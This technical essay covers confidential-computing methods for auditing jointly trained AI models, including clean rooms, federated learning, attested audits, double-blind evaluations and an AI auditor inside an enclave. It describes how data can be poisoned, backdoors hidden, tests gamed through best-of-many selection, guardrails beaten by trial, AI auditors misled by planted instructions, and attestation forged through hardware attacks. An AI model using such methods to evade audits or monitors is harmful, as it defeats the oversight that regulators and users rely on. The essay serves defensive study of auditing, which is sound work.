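AWS and Snowflake both sell clean rooms where companies can train models together. Their instructions for these jobs mention neither enclaves nor attestation, so customers have to trust the operator. But each participant's data is hidden from the others in much the same way as the three hospitals' data.

In AWS's version, one member packages the training code in a container, a bundle of a program and the libraries it needs. Others contribute data tables and set rules for which code may use them. A query selects the training data, and a member starts the run. The model goes to a recipient whom the collaboration's creator chose at the start and can't replace later.

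Developers can't edit their code after attaching it to a collaboration. They have to attach a new version, which the data owners must then allow. To save time, AWS recommends that owners use wildcards in their rules during the first few rounds of development, so that developers can attach new versions without asking again. If an owner forgets to remove the wildcard afterwards, developers can keep attaching new versions that the owner hasn't specifically approved.

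Some settings are hidden even from members who approved the code. According to AWS's *IAM behaviors for Clean Rooms ML Custom Models*, other accounts can't see a training run's hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) or its environment variables (values passed to a program when it starts). A developer could write a program that skips a cleaning step under one setting, and the other members wouldn't see which setting the run used. Any active member can also delete the data associated with a trained model or its input, so that data may be gone by the time an investigator looks for it.

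Members decide who receives full logs and who receives only error summaries, which give the type of error, its message and the line of code where it occurred (AWS, 2025). They can have personal information or all numbers removed from what they share, and can add noise to the training metrics. These precautions are sensible because a program could print patient records into its log. But someone looking for bad data would want the exact numbers, for example to see whether the model's error jumps whenever it reaches one hospital's scans.

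AWS (2025) also offers synthetic training data for classification and regression models. The service generates artificial records with statistics similar to the originals, and the training code receives only these. This protects patients' privacy, but it would presumably make faults harder to trace, since an artificial record doesn't come from any one hospital.

Snowflake's *ML Jobs in Data Clean Rooms* describes a similar service in which participants approve code by its hashes. Snowflake promotes this to advertisers as a way to keep their code hidden from the companies that supply the data. The paper says, "If code review is needed, it should be done offline." A data owner who wants to read the code therefore has to ask the developer for a copy and check that its hashes match. Even if they match, Snowflake can substitute newer versions of the underlying libraries when it updates the clean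 room, unless the developer has fixed their versions.

Approval of the code doesn't cover data added later. Snowflake promotes pipelines that rerun automatically as new records arrive, so a contributor could supply good records until everyone has approved it, then supply bad ones a month later.

Snowflake's logs contain whatever the developer's script prints, so a script that prints only "training complete" leaves little to read. By default, the company running the job can fetch about the last 100 kilobytes of the logs directly and query a separate table for the rest. The owner of the collaboration can turn off log access for everyone.

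In a medical example from Databricks, a data owner runs code that trains a model to predict hospital readmissions but can't directly inspect that code. So in all three services, a developer can hide its code from the owners of the data it uses.

Microsoft's *Azure Confidential Clean Rooms* is closer to what the three hospitals need. It runs in enclaves, and everyone whose dataset a query uses must approve it. The service keeps a tamper-resistant record of important events, and Microsoft publishes the source code of its own containers. But the limited preview handles only database queries, and customers who want to train models have to ask Microsoft. Microsoft also tells customers not to use the preview for personal data, which would rule out the scans.

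### Hidden updates in federated learning

Federated learning leaves the data with its owners. *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning*, by Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues, describes the usual procedure. A coordinator sends every participant a copy of the model. Each participant trains its copy on its own records and returns the changes to the weights, called an update. The coordinator combines the updates, applies the result to the model and sends out the new version for another round.

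The coordinator never sees the training records, so a participant can train on poisoned data, or skip the training and send made-up numbers. The updates are the main evidence of what each participant did. Suppose three hospitals send updates. Two would raise one weight by 0.2 and 0.3, and the third would lower it by 4.0. The coordinator could question the third hospital. It could also use the median change, 0.2, instead of the average, which is about −1.2.

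But updates can reveal the data behind them. The University of Washington's *Preserving the privacy of AI training data* describes attacks in which the coordinator reconstructs training records from updates. If this happened to hospitals, it would break their consent agreements with patients. Reconstruction gets harder as each update covers more records. *DLBOX*, by Hur, Kim and colleagues, cites work in which it became almost impossible when gradients were averaged over 10 samples, though a hospital's lawyers may still not want to depend on that.

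Secure aggregation removes the risk by letting the coordinator learn only the sum of the updates. In a well-known version by Bonawitz and colleagues, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number. One of them adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the random numbers cancel out in the sum. For the weight in the example, the messages might look like this:

| Hospital | True update | Random numbers | Number sent |
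|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | +7 − 6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.3 | −7 + 3 | −3.7 |
| C | −4.0 | +6 − 3 | −1.0 |
| Sum | −3.5 | 0 | −3.5 |

The coordinator gets the right total, but B now looks like the outlier, and C's number is the closest to zero. Real systems use random numbers from a much larger range, so each message looks random. The coordinator may notice that the total is strange, but it can't tell which party caused this and can't take a median of the original numbers.

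An enclave can restore some of these checks. Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues run the coordinator's program in one, so only attested code can read the individual updates. That code could take medians or discard outliers without showing the updates to anybody. But an automatic rule will make mistakes. It might discard an unusual update from the only hospital that treats children, or miss an attacker who carefully keeps updates within the normal range. Nobody can look into the doubtful cases, as a person normally would, because the updates are hidden from everyone.

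The same design puts each participant's training in an enclave, which stops a hospital from skipping the training or changing the code. It also makes each participant commit to its dataset beforehand by publishing a hash of the data combined with a random number. Without the random number, outsiders could test guesses about the dataset's contents. As Guo and colleagues point out, a hospital can still commit to bad data, but it can't change the data midway, after seeing how the model is developing. In an early test on small images, the enclaves and commitments together reduced training speed by 5%.

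### Tracing a mistake to a contributor

*Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) describes a system built before GPUs had enclaves. CalTrain trains an image classifier on encrypted data from several contributors, partly inside an Intel SGX enclave. For each training image, it stores a fingerprint, the label, the contributor's name and a hash of the image.

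An image's fingerprint is the set of values in the network's second-to-last layer when it processes the image. Images that the network treats alike have similar fingerprints. If a user finds that the model has misclassified a photo, CalTrain computes the photo's fingerprint and looks for the closest fingerprints among the training images with the label the model gave. Investigators then ask the contributors for those few images and use the hashes to check that they are the ones used in training.

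Gu and colleagues tested this on a face recognition model that other researchers had poisoned. A small stamp in the corner of a photo made the model identify anybody as the actor A. J. Buckley. For a stamped photo of the director Ridley Scott, all nine of the nearest training images were poisoned. For a stamped photo of the actress Eleanor Tomlinson, the nearest nine included poisoned images and three photos of women mislabeled as Buckley. The researchers checked the 1,000 training images labeled as Buckley by hand. They found that 49.7% showed him, 24.3% clearly showed someone else, and the links to the rest no longer worked.

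CalTrain can find honest mistakes as well as attacks, and the owners have to disclose only a handful of records. But it starts from a wrong answer that somebody has noticed, so it can't find a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet. A training image with a similar fingerprint is only a lead, since the similarity doesn't prove that the image caused the mistake. CalTrain also narrows its search by label, and a chatbot's answers don't have labels.

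The evidence for CalTrain is weaker than the face test suggests. For that test, Gu and colleagues used an existing poisoned model rather than one that several contributors had trained together in CalTrain. They also assumed that remote attestation had succeeded, because a licensing problem with Intel kept them from implementing it. They did train classifiers of small images in CalTrain, and training was 6% to 22% slower, depending on how much of the network ran in the enclave.

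### Letting only ordinary training code through

DLBox, from 2025, protects a data owner from a developer whose code is secret. Hur and colleagues describe a startup that trains a model on a hospital's data and takes the model away. The startup could write code that copies scans into the model's weights, then decode them later. In one test, a file in the format of an ordinary model could hold 17,060 of 60,000 small images copied this way. When the researchers also required the model to perform its task well, a subtler attack still leaked 2,470 images.

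DLBox keeps the startup's code outside the protected area that holds the data. The code can only ask trusted libraries inside that area to perform operations on the records, and it never receives the records themselves. DLBox tracks the operations and releases the model only if the training followed three rules:

- Every record went through the same preparation.
- The program measured the model's error on every record in the same way, and worked out the changes to the weights from those errors.
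- The changes came from all the records, with none left out or used twice.

These rules block the copying attacks because those attacks must treat some records differently or write data directly into the weights. The remaining attack, which tries to reconstruct images from an honestly trained model, recovered none in 100 attempts. Hur and colleagues accept that no system can completely rule out leaks, because a useful model must retain some information about its data.

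The 300 mislabeled scans would pass all three rules, because the program would treat them like every other scan. The third rule also seems to forbid code that drops suspicious records, so the hospitals would have to clean their data first.

A backdoor in the code might pass too. Hur and colleagues concede that a developer can apply the same function to every record and still single some out by having it ignore records that lack a certain feature. A startup could presumably use a similar trick to teach the model wrong answers for scans with a particular mark.

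DLBox also makes debugging difficult, because developers can't look at the record that crashed their program. The researchers suggest that data owners let developers see from tens to about a hundred records. This would give someone outside the hospital a chance to notice bad data. If 300 of the 60,000 scans were mislabeled, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 39% of the time, though the startup would need a radiologist to recognize it.

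The tests covered image models and small language models such as GPT-2. Training took 4% longer on average for the image models (38% at worst) and about 2% longer for the language models. The researchers used an ordinary GPU and assumed they could trust it.

### A signed record of every step

An ordinary attestation identifies the program that a participant started. Federated training can go on for many rounds, and a participant might follow the rules in one round and break them in the next. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) therefore produces a signed record for each step of each round, with hashes of the step's inputs, code and outputs.

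An auditor's software can then connect the records. If the output of one step has the same hash as the input of another, it draws a line between them, and the lines form a graph that leads from the finished model back to the datasets. Suppose the hospitals agreed to run a cleaning program on their data before training. Hospital B's records might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

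| Step | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Raw scans 4d… | Cleaned scans 9a… |
| Training, round 1 | Model 11…, scans 9a… | Update c3… |
| Training, round 2 | Model 2f…, scans 4d… | Update e8… |

In round 2, hospital B went back to the raw scans. The auditor can tell this without seeing any scans, and B can't easily blame someone else because each participant signs its own records. The graph would also show if someone had modified the training program or changed an update on its way to the coordinator. If the coordinator had left out one hospital's updates, lines would be missing from the graph.

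But if a hospital's labels were wrong from the start and it used the same file in every round, the graph would show no problem. The cleaning step helps only if the cleaning program recognizes the error. Guo and colleagues tried a small classifier that removes toxic text. It took 257 seconds per dataset and added about 2% to the training time, but it would not catch wrong diagnoses. A record also proves only that a computation took place at least once, so a hospital could pick the best of several runs unless the program fixes the random seed.

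VerifiableFL doesn't depend on keeping the contents of its protected environments secret. Participants can instead add noise to their updates before sending them, which limits what anyone can learn about a single record. In principle, the coordinator could still look for large outliers in the noisy updates, which it couldn't do with secure aggregation.

The researchers tested six models with four participants. Protection slowed training by less than 10% for five of them. The sixth, a tiny image model called LeNet, lost 29% of its training speed because so little of its running time goes to the training itself. Signing a record took about 3 milliseconds and hashing a gigabyte of data took about 0.7 seconds, so most of the slowdown probably comes from moving the model between separate virtual machines.

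These results show that the records add little running time for small models, the largest tested being a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. The experiments measured speed but did not test attacks, so the case that an auditor would catch a cheat rests on the design. The design keeps the signing key in a separate security processor, where leaks from the main program can't expose it. But AMD doesn't let outsiders load modified firmware onto that processor, so the researchers ran this part on a virtual one instead.

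### Why owners want secrecy

Joint training would be easier to audit if the owners pooled their data openly, but many would rather not take part than do that. Hospitals have made promises to their patients, and banks owe their customers confidentiality and compete with one another. Microsoft reports that SWIFT, which connects banks for international payments, is building a fraud detection system with data from its member banks, using federated learning and confidential computing. A thief who moves money through five banks may look like an ordinary customer at each one. A model trained on data from all five has a better chance of spotting the pattern, but the banks are unlikely to show each other their customers' payments to build it.

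Data owners also have a commercial reason not to share. A hospital may have spent years collecting and labeling its scans, which lose much of their market value once somebody else has a copy. Retailers have similar worries about their sales records. Snowflake explains that to measure whether an advertisement had raised a retailer's sales, companies used to need either a neutral third party to hold the combined data or a lot of custom engineering. Most advertisers didn't bother to measure it. Snowflake sells the replacement, but a cheaper and more private method probably does lead to more joint projects. It also removes the third party, who could have looked at both sides' records.

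Most of these reasons concern competitors or wholesale copying. They are weaker reasons to refuse an investigator who needs to see nine suspicious images out of 60,000. CalTrain relies on contributors agreeing before training to hand over such records if the model makes a mistake, because after a mistake the contributor at fault has the most to lose by agreeing. If that contributor has agreed but sends corrected images instead, their hashes won't match those of the originals. If it refuses, or has deleted the originals, the investigator has only its name and some fingerprints.

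## Running the auditor's tests inside the enclave

An auditor who isn't allowed to see a model or its training data may still be able to run a program on them. The auditor encrypts the test code and questions and sends them into an enclave, the developer does the same with the model, and only a signed result comes out. This keeps both the developer's weights and the auditor's questions secret. Test questions lose their value once a developer can train on them, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in about half of 31 models. Outside testing usually protects evaluators' secrets poorly, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025).

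### From the developer's model to the user's answer

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-step protocol: preparing the model, auditing it, and proving to users that they are talking to the audited model.

The first step is optional and makes a quantized copy, M_q, of the original model, M, in case M is too large for the enclave. The enclave starts from a published image, creates a new pair of keys and puts the public key in an attestation report. The developer checks the report, encrypts M so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it in. The enclave quantizes M, encrypts M_q and returns it to the developer. It also publishes, in a transparency log, a report that links the hash of M to the hash of M_q.

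A new enclave then runs the audit. The developer sends in M_q, and the auditor sends in the audit code AC and the audit data AD. The developer can't read the code or the data, so the auditor agrees on them with a regulator beforehand. The enclave runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated area from which neither party's code can tamper with the measurements. The code produces one overall result R, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refused. The enclave publishes R with a report that ties it to the hashes of M_q, AC and AD, and then shuts down.

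The algorithm printed in the paper omits R from the data that the hardware signs. An implementation that followed it would let a dishonest host attach a false score to a genuine report. According to the text, the report covers R, so the omission is probably a slip.

In the third step, an enclave serves the model to users. It downloads the earlier reports from the log and includes them in its own attestation. When the developer loads a model, the enclave hashes it and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the expected one. This check also catches accidental errors, such as deploying the wrong version. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the model's hash, the prompt and the audit result. A user who gets a harmful answer can take the statement to a regulator, and the company can't claim that another model wrote it.

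The protocol lets a developer have the quantized model, M_q, audited and then serve the unquantized model, M, on the grounds that the two behave alike. In tests, the quantized model produced toxic replies to 2.4% of prompts, compared with 2.6% for the unquantized one. On a multiple-choice exam, the quantized model scored 51.4% and the unquantized one 58.9%. A dishonest developer could look for a model that behaves well only when quantized. Serving users the audited M_q would remove this risk.

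Any change to a model's weights changes its hash, so each update needs a new audit. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), which outlined a similar scheme before Schnabl and colleagues built theirs, warns that developers may change their models more often than auditors can test them. A developer could rerun a fixed benchmark for every release but could hardly bring back a team of investigators each time.

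The third step also depends on companies that have not yet adopted it. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the programming interfaces of four AI vendors, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that none exposes the attestation of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Customers of these services can't yet check which model is answering.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested the protocol on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors, using Llama-3.1-8B quantized to 4 bits. They sent the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering multiple-choice questions, news summaries and toxic chat. For comparison, they also ran the benchmarks without an enclave and on a GPU.

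| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per hour | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $0.38 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor, 4 cores | 2.04 | $0.19 | $2.61 |
| Ordinary processor, 8 cores | 3.54 | $0.38 | $3.01 |
| L40S GPU, unquantized model | 202 | $0.89 | $0.12 |

The enclave was about 10% slower than an ordinary processor with the same number of cores, and it cost about twice as much because it needed a larger machine. Per token, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 times compares the ordinary processor with the GPU.

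Even at these prices, a single audit is cheap. An audit that needs 12,000 answers of 100 tokens each would take seven and a half days in the enclave and cost about $70, compared with under two hours and about $1.50 on the GPU. An auditor could accept that wait. But a chatbot's users would wait nearly a minute for each 100-token answer, so a company couldn't offer the third step on this hardware.

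### What confidential GPUs have changed

Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with enclave support to bring the overhead down to about five times. That was too pessimistic, since vendors measured single-digit percentage losses for inference, as described earlier. If a confidential GPU rents for the same price as an ordinary one, a 5% loss would raise the GPU price in the table from 12 cents to about 13.

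The models in these tests have also become more realistic. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried out a mutually secret evaluation with GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. The model and the data were both public, so neither side had a real secret to protect, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains. OpenMined is a nonprofit that develops PySyft, the software used in the trial. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* said the method still needed to become significantly more efficient before it could work for frontier models.

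That August, Google DeepMind announced tests of its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on one H100. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see their prompts. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with prompts from MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered topics including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately tested for harmful content in a Singaporean context.

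The two sides had to approve each other's code without necessarily reading all of it. Trask and colleagues solve this with an allow-list. A developer may black out parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts call only approved functions from open-source libraries. If those functions can multiply matrices but can't open a network connection, the evaluator knows that the hidden code can't send the prompts anywhere. An evaluator can hide part of its own method in the same way.

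Google's model didn't fit this scheme because it relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering to replace. AVERI knowingly accepted that some of the code couldn't be inspected. Google also owned the cloud and ran the service that signed and verified the attestation, and nobody outside Google could reproduce its builds of the guest operating system. The system that hid AVERI's prompts from Google therefore depended on Google at several points. Repeating the pilot on another company's cloud, with code that outsiders could inspect in full, would provide stronger evidence.

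Even so, the pilot showed that a large company would put a valuable model through the process. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review now delay such evaluations more than computing does. The pilot used only one GPU, and they name clusters of many machines as the next step. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that confidential computing did not yet work across several GPUs, but the eight-GPU measurements published in June supersede that finding.

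AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them themselves, while Schnabl and colleagues' design releases only a score. Releasing the answers helps the auditor and does the developer little harm, because anyone can get answers from a public model. But it requires more care with the evaluator's code, which might disguise pieces of the weights as answers. A score out of 500 could leak only about 9 of the roughly 32 billion bits in the quantized Llama model's weights.

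### More than two parties, and safeguards

Real audits can involve more parties than a developer and an evaluator. For example, a biosecurity laboratory might own the dangerous questions while another company owns the program that grades the answers. *Cove*, a 2026 framework, lets users build such an audit from reusable parts, whereas earlier systems needed a new protocol for each arrangement. One enclave could put the laboratory's questions to the model, and a second could grade the answers. Each would attest to its own stage, and anyone could check that the second enclave had graded the answers the first one produced.

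The framework can express three kinds of audit: confidential benchmarks, inference with attested capabilities, and bilateral capability checks. So far its developers have demonstrated a confidential benchmark from start to finish, using Intel TDX and the open-source software dstack. Dstack's original contributors, Yin, Wang and Miller, list support for H100 and Blackwell GPUs, so a version for larger models seems feasible.

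Attestation can also cover a safeguard that runs while people use a model. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes an enclave that runs a developer's secret AI agent with a public guardrail, a program that checks the agent's inputs and answers. Each answer can come with a signed statement that the guardrail ran. The researchers altered the guardrail's code, the attestation and the answer in turn, and verification detected the change every time. The enclave added 25% to 38% to response times, which people chatting with a bot would probably tolerate.

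The guardrails themselves did much worse. Llama Guard 3, which looks for unsafe content, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its alarms were false. A fact-checking guardrail caught 81% of the false answers but also rejected 39% of the true ones. When a guardrail misses a harmful answer, that answer gets the same valid signature as a harmless one. A malicious developer can also test an agent against the guardrail's public code until the agent gets past it. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

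The same is true of an attested audit. If the test is weak, even a perfect score is only weak evidence about the model, no matter how well the enclave proves that the test was run.

### Searching training data that nobody may read

An auditor can learn a lot about a finished model from its answers, but training data is harder to test confidentially because the most informative output is often a record that its owner wants to protect. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) proposed that an auditor receive only the results of targeted tests, such as a search for signs of fraud, with proof that the tests ran correctly. A training enclave is a convenient place to run such tests because it already has to decrypt every record.

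The simplest test is a keyword search. The auditor sends in an encrypted list of phrases, and the program counts how often each one occurs as it reads the records. This takes almost no computation, but the counts can be hard to interpret. If "reward model" occurs 3,000 times, the auditor can't tell whether the matches come from ordinary research papers or from documents somebody planted.

A semantic search, which ranks passages by meaning, as in Anthropic's auditing game, should also require relatively little computing. Reading a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. A search model with 100 million parameters would therefore need about a three-thousandth of the computing used to train a model with 100 billion parameters on the same text. The auditor would have to choose the queries before the run, or have the enclave store an index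 for later. At 1.5 kilobytes per document, an index of 10 billion documents would take 15 terabytes.

Reading the results is a bigger problem than computing them. In the game, the search ranked one of the planted documents 20th. Someone who read the first 20 results would have found it, but an auditor who received only the 20 similarity scores would have learned very little.

Duplicate scans look for passages that recur in many documents, as a backdoor's trigger might. Anomaly scans look for unusual records, such as those the model predicts least accurately. Both would also flag a lot of harmless web text, so a person or program would have to sort through the results.

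An auditor could use interpretability tools to examine checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a developer saves during training. The auditor might look for when a suspicious feature first appears, and then for the data the model had just been trained on. But as in the auditing game, someone would have to read the data to work out what a feature means.

The table includes several systems that earlier sections described.

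| Test inside an enclave | What could come out | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark on a finished model | A score, or the model's answers | Run on a proprietary Google model |
| Distribution of an attribute in the data | A table of counts | PAL\*M ran it on 74 million text records |
| Classifier applied to every record | A count, or a filtered dataset | VerifiableFL ran a small filter for toxic text |
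| Search for the training examples closest to a bad answer | A few records, from their owners | CalTrain did this for small image models |
| Keyword and semantic search | Counts, scores or passages | Only an AI auditor's search of code repositories, with an emulated enclave |
| Duplicate and anomaly scans | Counts, or a list of suspicious records | Apparently only an idea |
| Interpretability on training checkpoints | Feature activity over time | Apparently only an idea |

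An enclave can also check the training procedure while it runs. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* describes how to check that the program limited how much each record could influence the model and added the required noise. These steps protect the privacy of the people in the data, but the check doesn't show whether the data contained anything harmful.

A developer might also submit a clean dataset for the search and train on a different one. Property attestation prevents this if the search and training reports contain the same dataset hash, but the developer still chooses what goes into the dataset. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) raises this problem for cryptographic proofs of training and suggests verifying that trusted parties independent of the developer generated the data. This would work better for a model trained on hospital records than for one trained on text from across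 the web.

### An investigator who can only answer yes or no

Auditors usually don't know at the start which test they need. In Anthropic's auditing game, they used each discovery to choose the next question. If a data owner had to approve every test and its output, this work would be much slower, and the owner would learn what the auditor suspected.

One solution is to run the auditor inside the enclave too. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes an AI auditor that can list, read and search private files. An outside verifier asks it questions, and it may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The verifier can choose each question based on the last answer, but never sees the files or the auditor's reasoning.

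Four possible replies carry at most two bits of information. If *K* is the number of questions the data owner allows, the verifier can learn at most

*K* × log₂ 4 = 2*K* bits.

With 40 questions, that comes to 80 bits. Rowstron suggests allowing the auditor about 50 file operations per question, or 2,000 in all, so it can still investigate quite freely.

That limit protects large secrets well. At 80 bits per session, stealing the 32 billion bits of the quantized Llama model would take 400 million sessions. But the limit does little to protect small secrets, because a single question could reveal whether Jane Smith is recorded as having cancer in a hospital's data. A system for personal data would need further rules, such as refusing questions about individuals.

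Rowstron tested the system on the code of 21 published computer science papers. Among other things, the AI auditor helped decide whether the code did what the paper described. When Rowstron swapped in the wrong papers, the verdicts on this question were all correctly "no". The system also detected that the code for *Agentic Witnessing* itself did not yet include the limit on questions described in a draft of the paper.

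The verdicts were less reliable on vaguer questions, such as whether the code was complete or of production quality. These have little to do with the paper, so swapping the papers should hardly have affected them, yet 18 verdicts changed. Rowstron puts this at less than 20% of the answers, which is right if the total includes all five questions. But only three of the questions were vaguer ones, and 18 of their 63 answers changed, or 29%. An outside verifier who sees only "true" or "false" can't tell which answers were borderline.

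This was also an easier setting than a sealed training run. Rowstron emulated the enclave and sent the files to a Gemini model outside it, which the owner of sealed data would presumably refuse. A smaller model could run inside the enclave, though probably with worse results, and confidential GPUs should allow better ones. The searches also ran on the data owner's computer, so the owner could see what the auditor was looking for and leave a file out of the results. Rowstron's auditor can catch an omission only if it later opens the missing file. Running the search inside the enclave would fix both problems.

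The files may contain instructions to the auditor, such as a hidden line telling it to ignore errors. Rowstron's system doesn't prevent this, but it keeps a signed record of every file the auditor read, so there is evidence of any cheating. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes removing invisible text before the AI reads a document and recording what was removed. That would help with white text on a white page, but not with visible instructions.

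With either method, the verifier doesn't learn why the auditor reached its answer. Rowstron's system writes a detailed log, but encrypts it so that only the data owner can read it. A regulator might reasonably ask for an independent person with security clearance to read the log and a handful of records whenever the auditor answers "unsure" or reports something serious. That would give up some secrecy for a few records instead of the whole dataset.

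### Tests that a developer can prepare for

Keeping test questions secret prevents a developer from training on them, but the developer may still know the topics and can learn from its scores. Trask and colleagues cite an AI company that tested 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard and then published the best. The same trick could work on a secret test. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each gives a safe answer 90% of the time. On 500 prompts, chance would move a typical score by about 1.3 percentage points, and the best of the 27 would probably score two or three points too high. Schnabl and colleagues' transparency log would expose this because it would also show the other 26 results.

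Anyone who approves the auditor's code might also learn how to pass the test. Schnabl and colleagues therefore show the code to a regulator instead of the developer, and rely on the sandbox and the single result to protect the model. Trask and colleagues let the evaluator black out sensitive parts of the code. Rowstron publishes the auditor's code and withholds only the questions, which the data owner can read in the log once the session ends. Rowstron's approach seems the most promising for open-ended investigations, because the data owner can inspect the code once and the verifier can then bring new questions to each session.

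The developer should publish the hashes of the model and dataset before the auditor chooses the tests, so that it can't adjust either one to suit them. The developer can still prepare for the tests it expects, so the auditor should be able to run new ones later, when someone discovers a new kind of attack. Later tests on the training data are possible only if the encrypted records and their keys still exist, so the parties need to agree to keep them before the training run begins.

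## Attacks on the hardware and what they do to an attestation

A signed record of a training run is trustworthy only if the hardware that signs it is secure. Intel and AMD design their enclaves to withstand an operator who controls all the software on a server, but they offer no guarantee against someone who can open the server and attach equipment to it. That is reasonable for a hospital that rents machines from a large cloud company. But a developer being audited may own the server and have that physical access.

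In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2025) lists protection against software attacks for confidentiality and integrity, and also against replay, which means feeding the processor old data in place of new. Against physical attacks, it lists only partial protection for confidentiality and none against replay. Integrity is partially protected in the stronger of two modes and unprotected in the weaker one. AMD makes a similar distinction. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, explains that customers distrust the cloud company as the operator of the hypervisor but trust it not to tamper with the chips.

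### Attacks since October 2025

Researchers have recently shown that this gap is cheap to exploit. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describe attacks that use small devices attached to a server's memory. Software attacks have also broken AMD's enclaves, including the one in *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) and BadFuse, described in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026). Two more attacks, Mior and Skyfall, became public in November 2026.

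| Attack | Hardware | Access and cost | Forged reports? | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Physical access and control of the host's software; under $1,000 | Yes, on Intel, which also undermines NVIDIA's GPU attestation | Both companies call physical attacks out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | Yes | AMD acknowledged the flaw and fixed it in firmware |
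| BadFuse, May 2026 | AMD EPYC Milan, the first chips with SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software and firmware | Yes, for any firmware version | AMD saw no need to act |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | One brief visit, then control of the host's software; $159 in parts | Yes, on Intel TDX | The researchers told both companies in advance; Intel's 2025 paper had already ruled out replay protection |
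| Mior, November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP, tested on a Zen 5 chip | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card | Yes | AMD fixed its firmware and planned to send server makers an update in December |
| Skyfall, November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor | No, it leaks data | AMD fixed its microcode and planned to send server makers an update in November |

TEE.fail works because Intel's and AMD's server chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who records enough encrypted traffic can work out some of what it contains. Chuang and colleagues recovered the key an Intel machine uses to sign its attestation reports, and could then sign any report without running an enclave. The machine was fully patched and had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a verifier would have had no reason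 to reject the forged reports. Earlier work had put the cost of the recording equipment at around $170,000.

The researchers also passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own and ran unprotected GPU jobs, all without compromising the GPU. Only the confidential virtual machine connects NVIDIA's token to the job, so if the developer can forge that machine's report, the token proves only that a correctly configured GPU exists somewhere.

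DDRop makes selected writes to memory disappear, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. The old data still decrypts correctly, and the processor keeps no record of which version is the latest. De Meulemeester and colleagues ran their own virtual machine, which could have contained any backdoor, and got the hardware to sign a report with a legitimate virtual machine's measurement. Intel's stronger integrity mode didn't prevent this. Earlier devices for attacking DDR5 memory were bulky and slowed the memory down, so somebody might have noticed them. DDRop's device runs at full speed and takes minutes to install.

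Fabricked and Mior need no such device. When an AMD server starts, a security co-processor on the chip fills in a table of who may use each page of memory. Both attacks divert some of these writes, which leaves the table incomplete and lets the hypervisor access memory that should be off limits. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior's debugging test, which gave the host access to a virtual machine's memory, succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, the researchers copied a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious one. Mior needs a device such as a graphics card to receive the diverted writes, but a training server already has several.

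### The vendors' case

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company will not provide any mitigation for TEE.fail, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says its position is unchanged. The companies have a fair argument, because an attacker would have to get into a guarded data centre, find the right server among thousands and install a device unnoticed. A cloud company could do this more easily, but *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) argues that the damage to its reputation and future revenue would far outweigh the gain. When TEE.fail came out, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. The primer on SEV-SNP goes further and says that these attacks confirm the decision to exclude physical access from the threat model.

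This argument works for customers who distrust a cloud company's software but trust the physical security of its buildings. It fails for a developer that trains in its own data centre, because the developer employs the guards. Chuang and colleagues found a similar problem in cryptocurrency networks, some of which let anyone join with a machine kept anywhere, as long as it presents a valid attestation. Even in a neutral data centre, technicians might take a bribe, and De Meulemeester and colleagues point to the further risks of tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement. The vendors' argument also does not apply to Fabricked, BadFuse or Mior, which require no visit to the building.

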